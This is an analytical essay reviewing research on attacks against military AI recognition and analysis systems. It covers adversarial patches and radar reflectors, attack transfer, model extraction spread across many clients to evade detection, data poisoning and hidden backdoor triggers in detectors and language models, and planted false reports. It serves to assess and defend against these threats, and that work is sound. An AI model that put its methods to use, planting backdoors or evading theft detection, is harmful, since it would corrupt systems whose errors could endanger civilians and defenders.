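The calculation assumes that the attacker can set every pixel. To do that against a military system, the attacker would have to break into the network between the sensor and the model. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of their RAND study, partly because an intruder with that much access could also do more destructive things. An attacker outside the network can change only the scene that the sensor records.

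An adversarial patch suits that situation. The attacker limits where pixels change rather than how much each one changes. The pattern can be garish, but it has to fit on a roof or on the ground beside the vehicle.

It also has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. The camera may be higher than expected, or at an odd angle, and a cloud may cover the sun. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and fine detail blurs. The attacker therefore optimises the patch *p* over many simulated views *v*:

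maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*v*(*x*, *p*)), *y*) over all *v*,

where *v*(*x*, *p*) is the scene *x* with the patch in it, as it would appear at one distance and angle and in one kind of light. Extra terms can penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This usually costs some strength, because a pattern that must work in thousands of views can't exploit the peculiarities of any one of them. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports an inverse relationship between how practical an attack is and how well it works.

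Tests that researchers call "physical" vary widely in difficulty. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested its camouflage physically by projecting it onto model vehicles fixed to a white board and photographing them with a smartphone. The detectors' confidence clearly fell. This is some evidence that the pattern still works with a different camera, but the test involved no flight, haze or mud.

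### Patches seen from the air

A car that fills a quarter of a street photograph may be only a few dozen pixels long in an overhead image, which is taken through a lot of air and from an angle the attacker doesn't choose. As the car shrinks, neighbouring patches of colour merge, and a fine black-and-white pattern becomes grey. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that distance doesn't necessarily help the attacker, since the camouflage loses detail even though the model also has less information to work with.

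Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Jeep in the high desert. With full knowledge of three detection models, they first added patches digitally to the models' own image sets, which cut detection to nearly zero. They then printed the patches, attached them to the Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). At around 100 feet, the patches could still disrupt a model, which marked the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the patches had no effect because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns, although the models could still find the Jeep.

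This experiment is useful but small. It involved one vehicle, and the researchers describe the field results without giving a success rate. Two of the models had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even when it carried no patch.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, give more numbers. They attacked one detector, again with full knowledge of it, using patches on a car's roof or strips on the ground around the car. They also tried random patterns, which is a valuable check because any large coloured sheet might confuse a model. These are the digital results, in mean average precision:

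| Pattern | On the roof | Around the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| Random | 20% | 27% |
| Calculated | 6% | 7% |

Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the calculation, but this table only partly supports that. On the roof, a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points of mean average precision lost. Their other measure, the average fall in the detector's confidence, supports them better, at 73% for the calculated roof patch and 29% for the random one. Mean average precision would probably matter more to an army concerned about missed vehicles. The choice of measure also affects their finding that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation doesn't help. The simulation made the patches weaker as measured by confidence, but slightly stronger as measured by mean average precision.

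The field data cover three cars and 7,351 video frames, filmed from about 40 metres up at one site and by a drone at about 60 metres at another. At the first site, roof patches reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. At the second, the range was 21% to 75%. Patterns around the car had lowered confidence most in computer tests, but in the field confidence remained at 43% of normal in one setting and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the ground depend on exact alignment.

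These figures don't measure how often the detector missed a car. If its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the car disappears from a system that shows detections above 0.5 but remains visible in one with a threshold of 0.25. The field results also include no random pattern for comparison, and the paper cites an earlier publication for them, so the flights may be older than 2026. Still, the results make it unlikely that RAND's 100 feet is a general limit. How far away a patch works depends on its size, the camera and the lens, because these affect how many pixels the pattern occupies in the image.

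### Patterns made of radar echoes

An attacker can alter a synthetic aperture radar image only by adding or removing echoes, for instance with metal corner reflectors that send the radar's pulses straight back. Reflectors are bright from some directions and nearly invisible from others, so the pattern they create changes as the radar passes.

An attacker trying to fool radar recognition has one advantage over someone painting trucks, because radar images are hard for people to read. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reduces the need for visual subtlety. An analyst who would be suspicious of an absurdly coloured roof might not be suspicious of an extra bright spot in a grainy radar image. However, Zhang and colleagues expect bright reflectors to attract attention and prompt a second look with a camera.

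Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and searched for arrangements of four reflectors that would work from many directions. They used a physics-based simulation to generate the echoes and added them to images from MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. The best arrangements fooled the model 69.1% of the time. Randomly placed reflectors that covered the same directions fooled it only 7.4% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from optimizing the arrangement, unlike in Woo and Lee's roof test. When the attacker knew the direction exactly, the rate reached 99.2%.

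These attacks were only simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has yet published a validated flight test of one. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also assumes precise placement, and a crew would have to realign the reflectors whenever the vehicle moved. The model counted as "fooled" if it named the wrong type of vehicle, so a self-propelled gun mistaken for a tank would still be identified as a military target. Since Zhang and colleagues could train a model to recognize vehicles despite simpler reflectors, a developer who learned of these arrangements could presumably train on them too.

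### Attacking a model the enemy doesn't have

In most of these experiments, the attackers could read the model's parameters. A wartime enemy usually can't, so it would have to develop its attack on a stand-in model it had trained and depend on the attack transferring to the real one. Attacks transfer to the extent that models trained for the same task on similar pictures rely on similar cues. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial car detection unrelated to the radar paper with the same short title, treats transfer as the most practical option for an attacker.

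Zhang and colleagues measured how much the missing knowledge matters. They trained a small model to sort tiny photographs into ten categories, then attacked it while pretending to know more or less about it:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Design, training data and parameters | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
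| None of these | 18% |

Guessing at random would score 10%. An attacker who started with nothing therefore did almost as much damage as one who had stolen the whole model. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the defender's accuracy only from 18% to 20%. The test favored the attacker, who could alter every pixel. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the pictures were so uniform that any substitute model would end up close to the original. Military images from different sensors may differ much more.

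Later work on larger models also finds that attacks transfer between models, though their success varies widely. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports that average precision fell by at least 47.1% on detectors not used to design the camouflage. In Lemeire and colleagues' radar simulations, reflector arrangements calculated against one small model fooled a different one 76.9% of the time, but the attack succeeded less often for most other pairs of models, and one model resisted all the arrangements fairly well.

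*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, tests the patterns closest to ordinary military camouflage. They are made of angular patches in fixed woodland, desert, urban or night colours. On computer-generated people, a detector had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70 with random patterns of this kind and 0.26 to 0.29 with optimised ones. The researchers designed the patterns against one model, then tried them on several versions of four generations of the same detector family. The drop averaged about 0.37 and ranged from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least.

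All of those detectors used public parameters trained on the same large photo collection. The experiment therefore shows transfer between related models, which may be easier than transfer to an unrelated one. But related models may be common in practice. Because military images are scarce, developers often start from a public base model and train it further on their own data. Woo and Lee built their aerial detector this way. According to Wickramasinghe and colleagues, early radar recognition also used networks first trained on ordinary photographs, though more specialised designs followed. An enemy that guesses the right base model can download it, but still won't know what the later training changed. These studies don't show which base models, if any, Maven's suppliers use.

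### Copying a model by asking it questions

An enemy that can send inputs to the real model and see its outputs can build a better stand-in. In model extraction, the attacker submits many images, records the model's output for each, and trains a copy on the pairs. The copy can have a different internal design as long as its outputs are similar. The attacker can then calculate adversarial examples against it offline, where the owner can't observe the failed attempts.

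Defenders try to catch model theft by looking for unusual patterns of queries. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these defences examine each client separately and so assume that a thief uses one account. They presented the work at a military communications conference in May 2026 and aimed it at NATO, whose members increasingly connect many clients to shared services.

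Their experiment used a well-known defence of this kind. Against a single client, it caught a little under half of the malicious queries and raised no false alarms. When many coordinated clients divided the same queries among themselves, it caught none, because no client sent enough to trigger the statistical test. Pooling all the clients' queries raised the detection rate to 83%. The attackers then hid their queries in a large volume of ordinary traffic. The pooled defence still flagged nearly all of them, but about 99 of every 100 alarms were false. An operator would face the same problem as the analyst in the invented district, where harmless vehicles vastly outnumber launchers.

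The model in this experiment recognised handwritten digits. The published results measure whether the defence detected the theft, not how good the stolen copy was. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that watching clients one at a time won't stop an organised attacker.

An enemy also has to reach the model. On a classified network, it would need several stolen accounts or insiders to spread the queries across. Commercial services that sell a related model may be easier to reach. The defence would not help if the enemy captured a drone, because the enemy could then query the onboard model without limit.

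### RAND's case that hiding attacks matter less

In December 2022, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. In their view, such attacks require extensive knowledge of the target model, and the patterns rarely work outside the laboratory. A force can also hide things with older methods that cost less and often work better.

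They considered an enemy hiding one valuable asset from high-altitude surveillance. They estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at that range. It could protect only something that rarely moves, and nobody would want to repaint it every few days after the other side had spotted it and updated its model. A printed pattern also doesn't affect radar or the interception of radio calls, so the enemy would have to defeat several sensors at once.

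Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about older methods on recorded speech. A model that identified speakers from their voices was right 82% of the time. A well-known adversarial attack, which adds a barely audible hiss, reduced that to 70%. Plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. Zhang and colleagues also mention a newer attack on speaker recognition that requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings. Its inventors reported that it succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests over the air, though in quiet rooms. Zhang and colleagues thought that attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use.

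The claim that an attacker needs inside knowledge of the model is the weakest part of the case. In RAND's test, an attacker with no inside information cut accuracy from 73% to 18%, a drop described in the study as enough to disrupt operations. The later results on transfer also weaken the claim, and model extraction or a public base model could narrow the remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues answer that a good stand-in for a military model could be hard to build. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure the difficulty.

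The physical argument holds up better, at least for high-altitude surveillance. None of the newer field data comes from anywhere near 25,000 feet, the altitude in RAND's example of a realistic mission. The argument is weaker for small attack drones, because a drone diving at a truck gets close enough in its last seconds for any pattern on the roof to fill many pixels. Woo and Lee's range of 40 to 60 metres is relevant there. Whether a patch would still matter then depends on whether the drone has already locked on to the truck.

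RAND also calculates that if a patch works in 99% of frames, a model processing video at 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which should be enough to track it. RAND acknowledges in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The model would still make 18 correct identifications in a minute of video on average, but they might all fall within a single burst of 0.6 seconds, when the vehicle turns and the light catches it differently. An analyst would then see the vehicle identified only briefly and couldn't track it.

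Much of the evidence on cost supports RAND. Random patterns caused most of the drop in mean average precision in Woo and Lee's roof test, and the usual explanation of Russia's zebra-striped trucks involves no calculation. However, a force that is going to paint its vehicles anyway might pay little extra for an optimised design. The Fraunhofer patterns look enough like standard camouflage that soldiers could plausibly wear them. Colour may be the obstacle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports that switching to another palette removed most of the effect, and that the patterns tolerated only limited changes to even one colour. Dust and fading could also weaken the effect on real cloth.

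### False targets

The RAND study covered only hiding, but it opens with a false positive, a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a model classify it as a rifle. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) sorted the effects of a radar attack into three groups. The detector gave some objects very low confidence, missed others, and in some images reported many objects that weren't there. As the title indicates, this is only a step towards a physical attack.

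Several of the reasons RAND gives for not being alarmed don't apply to false targets. An enemy may need to fool the model in only a few frames to waste an analyst's time, whereas hiding a truck requires fooling it in nearly every frame. By RAND's arithmetic, a pattern that triggered a false detection in 1% of frames would produce one every 3.3 seconds, unless the software waits for several detections in a row. The pattern can also be conspicuous, since the enemy wants the system to notice it, and if it fails, the enemy loses only the price of the material.

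Suppose the enemy in the invented district lays out 1,000 printed sheets instead of decoy launchers, and the model flags 10% of them. The sheets would add 100 alerts and reduce precision from 48% to 31%. None of the field tests described here measured whether a model would flag as many as 10% of printed sheets. Analysts would probably reject most of the sheets on sight, so the main effect would be to waste their time.

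## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning corrupts the data a recognition model learns from, whereas an adversarial patch exploits the model without changing it. An attacker can therefore poison the data long before the model reaches a targeting staff, and may never find out which system it ended up in. As with patches, the evidence comes from research, most of it on everyday photographs and text.

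### Who can alter the data

Developers of a recognition model first collect pictures from military sensors, public datasets and the web. Anyone who can post or edit a picture on a site that developers copy can tamper with the training data. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, point out that there are too many pictures for analysts to verify that each one shows an enemy vehicle.

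People then draw a box around each object and label it. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders and crowdsourced labelling among the weak points. A dishonest labeller can mark launchers as trucks without any technical skill or knowledge of the model.

If the developer starts from a public base model, a company or university has already pre-trained it on a huge general collection of pictures, and that organization controlled the pictures, the labels and the procedure. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of its own pictures, which its staff, its contractors and perhaps a cloud provider can reach. When the seasons change or the enemy repaints its vehicles, the developer may retrain the model on new pictures from the battlefield, and the enemy supplies the scenes in them.

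### Wrong labels, altered images and backdoors

The crudest way to poison training data is to put false labels on genuine images. If an attacker labels enough launchers as "truck", the model becomes less likely to classify anything of that shape as a launcher. Anyone who compares the images with their labels can find the errors, and a test on correctly labelled images will probably reveal the problem too.

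A clean-label attack alters the training images but leaves their labels correct, so that the model learns to rely on the wrong cue. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) consider this a more realistic scenario because the attacker needs access only to the raw images. However, the alteration must change what the model learns without people noticing it.

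Attackers can plant a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger comes into view, with either mislabeled or correctly labeled training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), the trigger was a pair of reading glasses. When different people wore that pair, but not another, a face recognition system identified them as the person the attacker had chosen. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of its training data. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes a backdoor that researchers put into a satellite image classifier by changing labels. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) shows that attackers can also plant a backdoor with correct labels. A physical trigger then made a real ground robot read a right turn as a left turn.

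### How a trigger gets into a model

Suppose a model for the invented district notices only two things about a vehicle. Let *s* be 1 if the vehicle has a launcher's shape and 0 if it doesn't, and let *t* be 1 if it carries a yellow tarpaulin. The model computes

score = *as* + *bt* + *c*

and reports a launcher if the score is above zero. In the honest training data no vehicle has a yellow tarpaulin, so *b* never affects the loss and training has no reason to move it from zero.

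An attacker now adds pictures of launchers under yellow tarpaulins, labelled "truck". To fit all the data, the model must score a plain launcher above 0 (*a* + *c* > 0) and a covered one below 0 (*a* + *b* + *c* < 0), so *b* must be below −(*a* + *c*). With *a* = 2, *b* = −3 and *c* = −1, a plain launcher scores 1, a covered launcher −2 and a plain truck −1. The poison does not change the scores of the plain vehicles.

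Training a real model on poisoned data minimises

the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over clean images + the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′) over poisoned images,

where *x*′ is an image containing the trigger and *y*′ is the label the attacker wants. Since the trigger appears only in the second sum, a large model can usually make both sums small. Its accuracy on ordinary images then stays high.

An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal this. If a yellow tarpaulin appears in one picture in 100,000, a test on 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if one did appear, the miss would look like any other error. The model for the invented district would still score 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate on the test. If the enemy then covered 60 of its 100 launchers, the model would find about 36 of the remaining 40, so its real recall would be 36%. It would draw no boxes around the covered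 launchers, so nothing would direct a reviewer to them.

The trigger needn't look suspicious. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists T-shirts, sticky notes and exercise balls among the objects that researchers have used.

### Detectors are harder to poison

Most backdoor research concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A targeting system needs a detector, which has to find several objects and label each. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes backdoor research on detectors as in its early stages, and some of the first results look weaker when examined closely.

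A trigger used in the field can appear anywhere in the picture, at any distance. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on images with the trigger always in the same corner. When they moved the trigger around the image, the attack worked only about 4% of the time on average. They then used a real object, a mug, as the trigger and varied how it appeared during training. By their own measure, this attack was about 37% more effective than earlier ones, and it didn't reduce the detector's ordinary accuracy.

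Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that researchers had also been overcounting successful attacks. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, an earlier attack made detectors give the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked objects. But between 45% and 76% of the objects, depending on the detector, also kept a box with the correct label. In those cases, an analyst would see two boxes with different labels on the same vehicle, which would at least be a warning.

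Dunnett and colleagues then compared attackers who could alter only the training data with one who also controlled the training procedure. Altering the data made the detectors miss between 29% and 98% of marked objects, depending on the method and the detector. When the attacker also controlled the training, all three detectors missed about 97% or more. That attack lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point of mean average precision on two detectors and six on the third. A developer who had also trained a clean version might notice the six-point loss, but someone who downloaded the finished model would have nothing to compare it with.

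The trigger, a blue square, also worked on physical signs. When Dunnett and colleagues added it digitally to pictures of traffic signs, 93% to 98% of the signs went undetected. In photographs of real signs with the square attached, 60% to 85% went undetected.

### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested the attack on military vehicles. They found no suitable public dataset, so they collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from online sources. They pasted a colourful patch into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two existing detectors on this data, aiming to make them associate the patch with military trucks.

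The results for the newer detector show how much poisoned training data the attack needed. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the ranges cover nine patch sizes.

| Share of training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | |
| 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

The older detector was slightly more vulnerable, with the attack succeeding up to 52% of the time at the highest level of poisoning. But poisoning heavy enough to make the attack work half the time also made the detector so poor on ordinary images that its owner would probably have noticed.

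It is also doubtful that the attack produced a backdoor. The detectors often labelled clean images "military truck" at least as frequently as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false labels seem to have caused the errors more than the patch did. They describe current poisoning attacks on detectors as underdeveloped, but warn that the stealthier methods already used on classifiers could become a much greater risk if someone adapts them to detectors.

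In a dataset of this size, 40% is fewer than 600 images, so the share is less prohibitive than it sounds. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker would need 40% of a million-image dataset or only a few thousand images.

The other half of the study covers AutoDetect, a filter that looks for patches before training starts. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small area of a picture and flags the picture if the largest error is unusually high compared with those in a set of clean images.

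AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military images. The score is the probability that the filter rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing method built to locate patches scored 0.90 on the same images but did much worse on two larger civilian collections, where AutoDetect scored about 0.97.

These are good results on a fairly easy task. AutoDetect worked best when the patch was the same size as the areas it examined, but a defender can't know the patch size in advance. It barely detected the smallest patches, and a picture of a banana was harder to detect than a checkerboard. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches that small can do much harm. But in their own attack tests, the smallest patch had the highest success rate at that dose, the 39% in the table, although false labels may explain that too.

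The filter also needs some clean images for comparison (99 were enough in this study), and Liezenga and colleagues expect it to fail against poison that isn't a patch. They inserted every patch digitally, into pictures taken mostly from the ground. They didn't test whether a detector trained without the flagged images would work properly.

False alarms matter less in filtering training data than in targeting. Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a set of 100,000 images with 250 poisoned, it would flag about 5,200, only about 240 of them poisoned. The developer could discard all 5,200. That might hurt the model if the discarded images included most of the pictures of a rare launcher, and about a dozen poisoned images would still get through.

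### The 250-document study

Language models learn from far more data than recognition models do, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the natural assumption that so much clean text would dilute any poisoned samples.

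Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words and fragments. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

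The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For the largest model that is

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Complying with harmful requests is more purposeful than producing gibberish, but planting this behaviour required access to the fine-tuning data, which outsiders usually don't have.

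ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, says the result applies to a language model "of any size", which goes beyond the experiment. It also says the Pentagon already uses commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. Such models learn partly from public text, so attackers could in principle plant backdoors through that text. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training after pre-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

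For targeting, the type of behaviour matters most. If a language model began to write gibberish about a suspected launcher, the officer reading it would see immediately that something was wrong. The attack would cost the staff a tool for a while. A dangerous backdoor would make the model write something fluent and false, for example that a site is empty whenever a certain unit's name appears. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could do that, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. It also says nothing about how many images it takes to corrupt a recognition model. (False documents that a model reads while it is already in use are a separate problem, since they don't need to enter its training data.)

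### Poisoning the next version

An enemy that controls what the sensors see can influence retraining without breaking into a network. In a hypothetical case from the Modern War Institute, an enemy paints a red star on the armoured vehicles it expects the other side to photograph. Analysts label the vehicles correctly, and the model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars to hide its vehicles, or paints them on civilian vehicles. Starck and his co-authors compare this to the phantom army the Allies used to mislead German analysts before the Normandy landings.

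Developers often test a retrained model on images set aside from the new collection, but those images contain the stars too, so the test can favor a worse model. Suppose the enemy in the invented district has marked 95% of its launchers and none of the trucks. A model that looked only for stars would find 95% of the launchers in the test images and raise no false alarms. The old model found 90% and wrongly flagged 1% of the trucks, so a developer who went by the scores would switch to the new one. Once the enemy removed the stars, the new model would find nothing. A real model would probably combine the star with other cues, so its performance would fall less.

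The scheme is hard to carry out because the enemy has to mark most of its vehicles for as long as the other side collects pictures, without knowing when that is. Older pictures without stars would weaken the association, and a developer might notice the stars. Russia's zebra-striped trucks could have a similar effect on Ukrainian models, but nobody has reported one.

Decoys could also corrupt the labels. If reviewers mistake a convincing dummy for a launcher, and a developer later uses their decisions as training data, the next model will learn to classify such dummies as launchers.

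### Poison in the base model

An enemy can also poison a model before the military developer collects any data. According to Liezenga and colleagues, building military recognition software without pre-trained models or open datasets is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. A developer who downloads a base model relies on training that somebody else controlled. Dunnett and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time in that situation.

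The developer's own fine-tuning might remove the backdoor. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that a small amount of trusted, clean data could greatly weaken backdoors in classifiers. But when Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, the detectors still missed more than 40% of marked objects in most cases. A military developer would probably use more images and would usually also teach the model new categories. The experiment didn't test whether teaching new categories would remove the backdoor.

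Hershkovitz concludes that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network, by corrupting a public model or dataset that its developers reuse. It may be harder to get the right developer to choose the poisoned model. Popular base models tend to come from well-known companies and laboratories, so the adversary would have to tamper with one of those models or publish a competitor good enough to attract users. If that succeeded, the same backdoor could reach every unit whose software was built on that model.

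### Poisoning as a weapon

No poisoning of a military system appears to have been publicly confirmed. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but his four main cases come from outside the military: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection; a Russian-linked propaganda network; and a research study on doses of the drug warfarin. For military systems, he describes what poisoning could do. One of his examples there, a sticker that made a model misread a stop sign, is an evasion attack rather than poisoning, because the researchers fooled a model that had already been trained.

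No case has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A system with a dormant backdoor appears to work normally, and an armed force that found one would have good reasons not to disclose it.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army judge advocate, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of adversaries' reconnaissance and targeting systems before a war begins. Enemy drones might then fail to identify American vehicles. Conti expects poisoning to cost the attacker little and the defender a great deal, and he thinks an engineer recruited inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of success. Enemy commanders who distrust their software could also return to slower human methods.

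Conti would conduct such operations under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning activity abroad that the government does not acknowledge. Covert action requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind these peacetime operations, but he would still apply three of its principles. Distinction would limit the poisoning to military systems. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and necessity requires a concrete military advantage.

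Proportionality is the hardest to satisfy, because a weapon that misidentifies its target may still hit something. Conti acknowledges this and proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This safeguard requires a backdoor that stays inactive the rest of the time, which Liezenga and colleagues did not achieve. Their poisoned detectors also classified images without the patch as military trucks, and one of the three vehicle types in the data was the civilian car. An attacker who can reach only the data might leave the enemy with a system that is more likely to fire on civilians. The red-star scheme is worse if the enemy paints the stars on civilian vehicles to draw fire onto civilians.

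Keeping the poison secret can also conflict with the aim of making enemy commanders distrust their software, because they won't lose confidence in it unless they notice its errors. If they discover the poison, they can blame the United States for any civilians the system has killed, as Conti concedes, and the accusation would have some merit. He also acknowledges that an enemy may keep using a damaged system because it still destroys things.

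Another objection is that adversaries could retaliate. By Conti's own account, the United States would be particularly exposed because its military and related systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets, which an adversary could poison in the same way.

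## False reports in data fusion and language models

An enemy with no access to the training data can still feed false material to the finished model. Even if a recognition model labels every picture correctly and a language model summarises every document faithfully, the staff will get a wrong answer if the material is false. To plant it, the enemy mainly needs a fair idea of what the other side collects.

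### What an enemy can plant

An enemy can leave a forged movement order where the other side will capture it, or read one over a radio link it knows the other side monitors. An experienced intelligence officer would ask how the order turned up and why it was so easy to get. Software that extracts unit names and locations from thousands of pages may record the location but not how the order was obtained. Language models also make forgery easier, since they can write months of dull correspondence to surround the false order.

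An enemy that can make a synthetic satellite image doesn't need to build a decoy. It would have to break into a military's own archive to plant the image there, but intelligence staffs also get images from commercial suppliers and social media. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that false footage flooded social media at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, including satellite images that purported to show damage to the American military. The makers were probably aiming at the public, but intelligence staffs that monitor social media could have collected the images too.

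Planted posts take even less effort, and they add to the errors already on social media. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, cites a misinformation rate of 9% in Twitter communities of open-source intelligence professionals, who study public material. The figure comes from an automated analysis of 1.96 million tweets. Even before an enemy adds any more, if 9% of posts are false and the errors are independent, a summary of ten posts will include at least one false post about 61% of the time.

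An enemy can also alter one entry in a genuine record, such as the owner in a company register, a line in a cargo manifest or the listed use of a building. The other entries are true, so spot checks on them will pass. False ship-tracking broadcasts get into commercial databases in a similar way.

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

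### Mixing open and classified sources

Military decision software generally works better with more data, which gives its operators a reason to combine classified intelligence with commercial and public material. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that each addition makes the system more useful and more exposed. To get a false report into a system that uses only classified intelligence, an enemy has to fool a satellite or an intercept station, or turn an agent. If the system also takes in public posts, the enemy can publish the false report as a post.

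A combined report can look more reliable than its sources. If it draws on a classified intercept, the whole report is classified, including any sentence that came from a public post. The marking protects the intercept but doesn't help a reader tell which sentences to doubt.

Other countries have this problem too. In September 2026, Anthropic said that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to help build software that tracked American naval forces from public information (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The material included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and queries for commercial satellite images. The US Navy could in principle mislead such a system with false broadcasts, without breaking into it.

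Using more sources should make deception harder, because a satellite image can show that a post is false, but this depends on the system tracking where each claim came from. Otherwise, several easily produced public reports can outweigh data from a good sensor.

### Three reports from one source

Suppose a staff in the invented district thinks there is a 10% chance that a missile launcher stands at a certain farm. Three reports then place one there: a social media post, a captured delivery note and an entry in a commercial database. Each report is five times as likely to appear if the launcher is at the farm as if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

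odds after the reports = odds before × 5 × 5 × 5.

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Three independent reports raise the odds to 125 to 9, or 93%.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that, whether or not the launcher is at the farm, an error in one report doesn't make an error in another more likely. If the delivery note and the database entry both repeat the post, the staff has only one independent report, and the odds are 5 to 9, or 36%. If an enemy wrote that post and would have written it whether or not the launcher was there, it isn't evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 10%.

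Mistaking copies for independent reports also weakens later checks. Suppose the staff checks the farm by satellite and the recognition model, with the same 90% recall and 1% false-flag rate as before, finds nothing. That result is about a tenth as likely if a launcher is there as if none is (0.10 / 0.99), so the staff should cut the odds of a launcher by a factor of ten.

| What lies behind the three reports | Chance of a launcher | After the satellite finds nothing |
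|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 93% | 58% |
| One genuine source, repeated | 36% | 5% |
| One enemy source that would report it anyway | 10% | 1% |

A staff that wrongly treats the reports as independent will still think a launcher is probably there, even after a search with a good sensor has found none.

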